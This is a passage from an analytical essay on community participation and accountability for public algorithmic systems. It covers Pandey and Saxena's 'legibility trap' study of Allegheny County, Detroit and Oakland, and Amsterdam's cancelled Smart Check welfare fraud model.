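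Data & Society's research programme *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* also warns that people may treat public input as a "permission structure" for bad outcomes. But the critics do not conclude that participation should stop, and Birhane and colleagues think it should grow. Six of that paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, companies with an interest in that conclusion, but Pierre and colleagues, who are all academics, also reject abandoning participatory design. Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations where nothing longer is feasible, if the organisers design them for the particular people and place.

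Limited participation can arguably be better than none. If flagged applicants spent one afternoon improving the county's warning letter, they would not change the score, but later applicants might understand the letter and reply in time to keep their payments.

The afternoon session would do harm if the county used it as a reason to cancel a public hearing, or told a court that applicants had approved the score. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by companies or other bodies cannot replace democratic decisions, particularly where the state can use force. The county could prevent much of the confusion by announcing beforehand which decisions applicants can influence and publishing afterwards what it changed. Applicants who knew they could influence only the letter could decide whether to attend, and the county could not easily present their attendance as consent to the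 score.

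## Does community research change the systems it studies?

Suppose the county's flagged applicants study the score and conclude that the county should stop using it. They would probably present their findings at a public hearing or to an advisory committee, and the officials who run the score would decide how to respond. Most evidence on what happens next comes from cases in which residents gave officials testimony or advice, often without a formal study. These cases are still a useful guide because research findings reach officials by the same routes.

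Information does little good if nobody has to act on it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that transparency about public AI systems is meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and supports some possibility of action. Applicants who learned that the score wrongly flags one family in five would still need an appeal, a vote or a court case in which to use that information.

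### What officials write down

Pandey and Saxena think that much of what communities say disappears when officials write it down. They take the idea from James Scott, who argued that states simplify the societies they govern into standard categories that officials can administer. The county might log public comments in a form with columns for the suggestion, the department responsible and the date of completion. A request for clearer letters would fit this form, but an official might enter a demand to scrap the score as a "concern about accuracy" or leave it out. The county could then truthfully report that it had consulted applicants and acted on most of their suggestions. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, and argue that it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

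Their evidence is 22 documents about three US cases: Allegheny County's child welfare tool, face recognition in Detroit, and police surveillance technology in Oakland, California. Most are official contracts, policies, evaluations and ordinances. They read each document with five questions in mind:

- Do community members appear in their own words, in paraphrase, as a statistic, or not at all?
- Which words describe what they said? "Feedback" and "refusal" suggest very different things.
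- Which words justify the decision, such as "data-driven" or "operational necessity"?
- Is the community's view a condition of the decision, or does it sit in an appendix?
- Did people say something elsewhere on the record that the official document leaves out?

Pandey coded all the documents, and Saxena independently coded them again. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed. The last question depends most on judgement, and they recommend that future work test it with more coders and more documents.

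In a 2019 set of questions and answers, Allegheny County called community engagement a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project, but did not report what anyone said at them. Another document names the outsiders the county consulted, who included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions participation by families the tool might score. According to Pandey and Saxena, the objection that poverty should not count as a sign of risk never entered the official record as something for the designers to consider.

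The claim that Allegheny County ignored the objection is weaker than it looks. Pandey and Saxena list a community organisation's document for Detroit and one for Oakland, but for Allegheny they rely instead on academic research for what families thought. They also leave out the county's published reply to Virginia Eubanks's criticism of the tool. Given that reply, the county did not ignore the objection altogether, though it may have done so when it designed the tool.

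### Testimony and a loophole in Detroit

Detroit's police added face recognition to Project Green Light, their network of surveillance cameras, in 2017. They bought the software from DataWorks Plus under a contract signed without public input or a council vote. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights organisations had opposed it at several council hearings.

In September 2020 the council voted on whether to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, who had also worked on the Our Data Bodies interviews, told councillors that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. Councillor James Tate replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. The council extended the contract.

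Pandey and Saxena argue that the council made Petty's objection easier to outvote. Petty was objecting to how the city treats its Black residents, but the council treated this as one preference about public safety to weigh against another. However, their source for the meeting is a report by the radio station WDET, which can show how Tate justified the vote to the public but not what the council's minutes included or left out.

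The coalition's campaign led to a 2021 ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy any new surveillance technology. In "exigent circumstances", or emergencies, the police can still continue or expand surveillance without the council's prior approval. The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council can approve their decision in a closed session. Petty predicted that the police would use repeated extensions to get around the law.

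Some exception is reasonable, since a city may not want to hold a public hearing during a kidnapping. But the council could have defined an emergency itself, made the permission expire after a fixed number of days and required the police to publish an account afterwards. Pandey and Saxena do not report how often the police have used the exception, so its effect on the law is unclear.

They also think that unanswered testimony does harm of its own. Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, they argue that people see themselves as political agents partly because they can speak and get a response, and that years of speaking without one wear this sense down. Their main evidence is Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted". One organiser's remark cannot establish a new kind of harm, although the experience is plausibly common. They propose requiring agencies to treat a failure to respond to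 testimony as a fault and to record what they did to correct it, which would be worthwhile in any case.

### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland residents have more formal power. They organised against a planned surveillance centre linked to the city's port, and in January 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. The commission then spent 18 months developing a surveillance ordinance, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018 (City of Oakland, *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council*, 2018).

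Under the ordinance, the council may approve a surveillance technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation and found that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. An early draft, the Oakland City Council's *Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* (2017), required city staff to notify the commission's chair even earlier, before they applied for a grant or asked companies for proposals. Departments must also report every year on how they have used each technology.

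Pandey and Saxena contrast Oakland's ordinance, which makes the council wait for community engagement, with Allegheny County's claim that it had made engagement a priority. They consider Oakland only a partial escape from the trap because the commission had no full-time staff to get information out of city departments.

The commission's chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city in September 2021 over documents he had requested two years earlier. The ordinance allows anyone to sue the city, and Hofer did so as an individual and as director of the non-profit Secure Justice, not on the commission's behalf, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021). The suit also alleged that the police had let the FBI see licence plate data, as Government Technology's *Lawsuit Says Oakland, Calif., PD Ignores Surveillance Policy* reported. The suit led to a settlement in 2024. Hofer and Secure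 Justice sued again in November 2025, alleging that the city had broken the settlement, its own rules and state law, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025).

By then the commission was facing a harder test, which came after the latest of Pandey and Saxena's documents. The police wanted a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety for 290 licence plate cameras, plus 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom. Local News Matters reports that the commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October 2025. The next month, more than 100 people signed up to speak at a council committee, most of them opposed, and the committee split 2–2, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). A different committee sent the plan to the full council anyway,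 which approved it 7–1 in December.

The commission can therefore delay a decision and make the council hear its reasons, but it cannot stop a purchase. Pandey and Saxena list "a binding no" among the things that set Oakland apart, but the council holds that power. The objections probably still had some effect, since councillors added safeguards before the vote against sharing data with agencies in other states, and a plan for five independent audits in two years.

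The city had still not signed the contract in August 2026, the reporter behind the Oakland Observer told Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). The existing cameras were still running, possibly under an agreement with the state highway patrol, but the additional ones had not been installed. The reporter did not know why, but mentioned speculation that the city was waiting for the outcome of litigation. If so, the right to sue has so far had more effect than the commission's vote.

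The commission has also struggled to fill its seats. Two of the nine were vacant in September 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). In June 2026, five commissioners attended, the minimum for doing business, and voted unanimously that the benefits of the police's plate readers outweighed the costs, according to the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Only three of the seven commissioners from the previous September were still listed. An advisory body's view can evidently change a good deal with its membership, so its votes are not a reliable measure of what residents want.

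### How far the argument goes

Three cases cannot show how common the legibility trap is. Pandey and Saxena reply that they chose the cases to show the different ways the mechanism appears, not because the cases are typical. This is a legitimate way to explain an idea but a poor test of whether the mechanism exists, and all three cases come from US places with organised campaigners and public records. Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a single case where good co-design, without outside legal authority, made officials answerable to a community over a public AI system already in use, and they found none. But this condition excludes most of the successes that community groups can claim. The Los Angeles activists, for example, saw two police programmes end without co-designing anything.

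Documents are also limited evidence of how people decide. A councillor who thought carefully about what Petty said but gave more weight to victims of crime would leave much the same record as one who ignored her. Interviews with the councillors might show the difference, but Pandey and Saxena chose documents because they wanted to study what officials put on record.

Officials may also have good reasons to decide against the people who testify. Voters elect a city council to weigh everyone's interests, including those of people who never come to hearings. In Oakland, 145 people spoke before the December vote. They were divided, so neither side spoke for the whole community. One supporter, a Vietnamese immigrant, argued that the cameras protected immigrant businesses from crime while the city was short of police. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants.

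This defence works best when elected representatives actually decide, in public and in time. It doesn't cover Detroit's original contract, on which the council never voted. It is also weaker where a system mainly affects a small group that the majority can easily outvote, such as families under investigation or people on benefits. Courts exist partly to protect such groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts that in 2020 a court in The Hague found SyRI, a Dutch system for spotting welfare fraud, unlawful under the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that protects private life.

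### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

A later Dutch project is a useful check on the argument because the city tried hard to act responsibly and recorded the objections. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software that would score applications for welfare benefits using 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. It would eventually replace the caseworkers who decide which applications go to investigators. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and the Pulitzer Center republished their account as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

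City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and advocates. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. Only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to run everyone's data through an algorithm. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on citizens without democratic control.

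The city removed age and some other variables and continued. In May 2022 it tested the model on recent applications and had staff check the results, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the figures in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Result of the first test | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
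| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30 percent more likely to face a needless investigation. The third suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, since flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a value judgement that benefit recipients could have helped to make, but the Participation Council had stopped engaging with the project by then.

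To correct the bias, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training the model. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. The model learned a weaker link between a non-Western background and errors, and the gap nearly vanished in testing.

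In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations than before, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. Lighthouse suggests that there were more investigations because the threshold for flagging was probably too low. More than half of the past cases used to train the model had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

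The city partly disagrees, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is more detailed, and its code and data are public. But privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests and returned only totals. The staff also could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results.

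Both accounts agree on the outcome. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

It is hard to say how much the Participation Council contributed to the city's decision to end the project. The council had warned about discrimination 20 months earlier, and the city removed variables on its advice before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, had also recommended ending the project. But the city went ahead despite the Participation Council's objection and stopped only after its own test went badly. By then, any hint of discrimination was politically dangerous because of a national scandal in which officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud.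 The alderman later told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing.

Amsterdam also only partly fits the idea that officials drop demands not to deploy. The city says plainly on its research site that the Participation Council wanted the project to stop. Its *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register fits Pandey and Saxena's description, because it lists the impact assessments, the human checks and the model's expected advantages but not the council's objection. The city now marks the model as out of use there, yet still claims that it treats most groups more equally than staff do. Neither recording the objection on one site nor omitting it from the other decided what happened.

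### Refusing a system

The Participation Council concluded that the system should not exist and stopped taking part in its design. Campaigners in Detroit and Los Angeles have also demanded that police give up a technology altogether. Researchers who expect a list of improvements may find such refusals frustrating, but an honest inquiry into whether to build something can conclude that it should not be built.

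De Zwart gives two reasons for refusing a model like Smart Check. The first is that its biases may be impossible to find. The city could balance wrong flags between migrants and others and still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. This is a strong argument against declaring the model fair, but a weaker one for dropping it, because it also applies to caseworkers, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, points out. De Zwart's second, more fundamental reason is that he doubts a government may legitimately judge what citizens will do from data on past behaviour. Making the model more accurate would not answer this objection, although caseworkers also rely on what they have seen other applicants do.

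Some objections were practical. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates thought recipients had more urgent problems, such as benefits that do not keep up with the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. Henk Kroon, who assists recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls" that make mistakes harder to correct.

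Refusing to take part is also an unreliable defence against participation-washing. In its account of Smart Check, Amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the development phase, although the participants had asked the city to stop.

The main argument against refusal is that the alternative may be no better. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers, who, according to the city's analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city learned this only because it tested its staff for comparison with the model. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials. Van der Vliet rejected the idea that refusing the software meant approving of the caseworkers, since her group had always said the existing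 process was discriminatory.

Refusing a system can also leave recipients worse off. If caseworkers flag about 70 in every 1,000 people and more than half of the investigations find nothing, at least 35 people go through a stressful investigation for no reason. A model that cut this number would have helped them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model. The first results gave little reason to expect success, but the 35,000 recipients who stood to gain or lose might have judged the prospect differently from the 15-member committee that represented them.

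Withdrawing has its own drawback, because the remaining decisions go ahead without the people who left. The Participation Council could have stayed and kept its objection on record, or left with a demand that the city first investigate its caseworkers. De Koning saw the council's position as fear of another scandal, and the demand for an investigation would have been harder to dismiss that way.

A group can avoid repeating the same refusal by getting it into law. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibits the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance, such as face recognition. Oakland's campaigners therefore do not have to defeat each new face recognition contract, whereas Detroit's would. The ban also prevents the city from adopting a better version later unless the council changes the law, which is the purpose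 of banning systems that people object to even when they are accurate.

### When objections have had an effect

Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions they consider necessary for real accountability: a legal power to refuse that exists before any consultation starts, an oversight body outside the agency, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews. One partial success is weak evidence that all four are necessary, especially since the commission has since lost an important vote. Oakland's ordinance also has an emergency exception like Detroit's, so the exception alone cannot explain why the cities differ. The three cases still give some idea of how much legal standing, independence and timing matter.

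| | Detroit, 2020 | Amsterdam, 2022 | Oakland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Could speak at hearings | Could give formal advice | Review before the vote, and a right to sue |
| Organisation | Independent coalition | Committee set up by the city | Volunteer commission, with independent groups alongside |
| Timing | Three years after the first contract | During design, before live use | Before the new contract, with cameras already running |
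| What followed | Council extended the contract, then passed an ordinance | City removed variables, ran a pilot and cancelled the project | Council approved the plan with audits, but the contract was still unsigned in August 2026 |

Legal standing lets people go to court when officials refuse them. Hofer had that option, while Petty could only speak again at the next hearing. Standing does not guarantee a result, and it helps groups with lawyers much more than a few applicants who meet in a library. But a law that requires officials to publish annual figures benefits everyone. Oakland residents know that police cameras recorded their city's number plates more than half a billion times in 2025 because the ordinance requires the police to report it.

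A community group's independence from the city matters most after a disagreement. Detroit's coalition lost the 2020 vote but went on to press for the 2021 ordinance. Amsterdam's Participation Council existed under a by-law, which the city council repealed in January 2024, two months after the alderman had stopped Smart Check. According to the City of Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the reason was an evaluation which found that the arrangement was not working properly. Nothing connects the repeal to Smart Check, but a committee that the city can abolish is in a weak position to oppose the city. Under the City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), at least six of the twelve seats on the Participation Council's successor go to benefit recipients or representatives of their organisations.

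A body can be independent of an agency without representing the people the agency watches. Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) describes Oakland's commissioners as "subject-matter experts". They know which questions to ask about data sharing, but a driver the police have mistakenly stopped three times would bring a different kind of knowledge.

Objections are easier to accept early in a project. By the time Detroit's council voted, the police had used the software for three years, and ending the contract meant taking away something they relied on. Amsterdam consulted its council before live use, but about two years after design began, when the team had a model to defend. An earlier meeting might have produced a different project, one that van der Vliet and de Zwart would have preferred, but it would not have settled the disagreement over whether to investigate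 applicants in this way.

Officials have reasons for consulting late. For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), Judith Townend interviewed eight civil servants and specialists in public participation about UK government projects. Most described a culture in which civil servants feared opening their work to public and media scrutiny. They also thought that engagement needed a budget and support from senior staff. Eight interviews cannot show how widespread this fear is, but officials who have it will naturally prefer to consult when a product is nearly finished. A legal duty to consult before purchase prevents them from waiting that long.

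Officials often act faster on evidence from inside their own agency. Police in Mountain View, California, discovered that a setting on their Flock cameras had let federal agencies search local data. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract, according to City of Berkeley (2026) meeting papers. In Amsterdam too, the decisive evidence came from the city's own test, and in Los Angeles the police department's inspector general supplied much of it after activists asked for a review. Community research may therefore have the most effect when it forces someone with full access to the system to investigate. The county's applicants might not be able to prove that the score is wrong, but fifty letters could persuade an auditor to examine the files.

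Community researchers would also need to choose carefully when to present their findings. They could file a records request to learn when the county's contract for the score expires. If they present their findings six months before that date, officials can act on them by not renewing. A month after renewal, the county would have to break the contract to act on the same findings.
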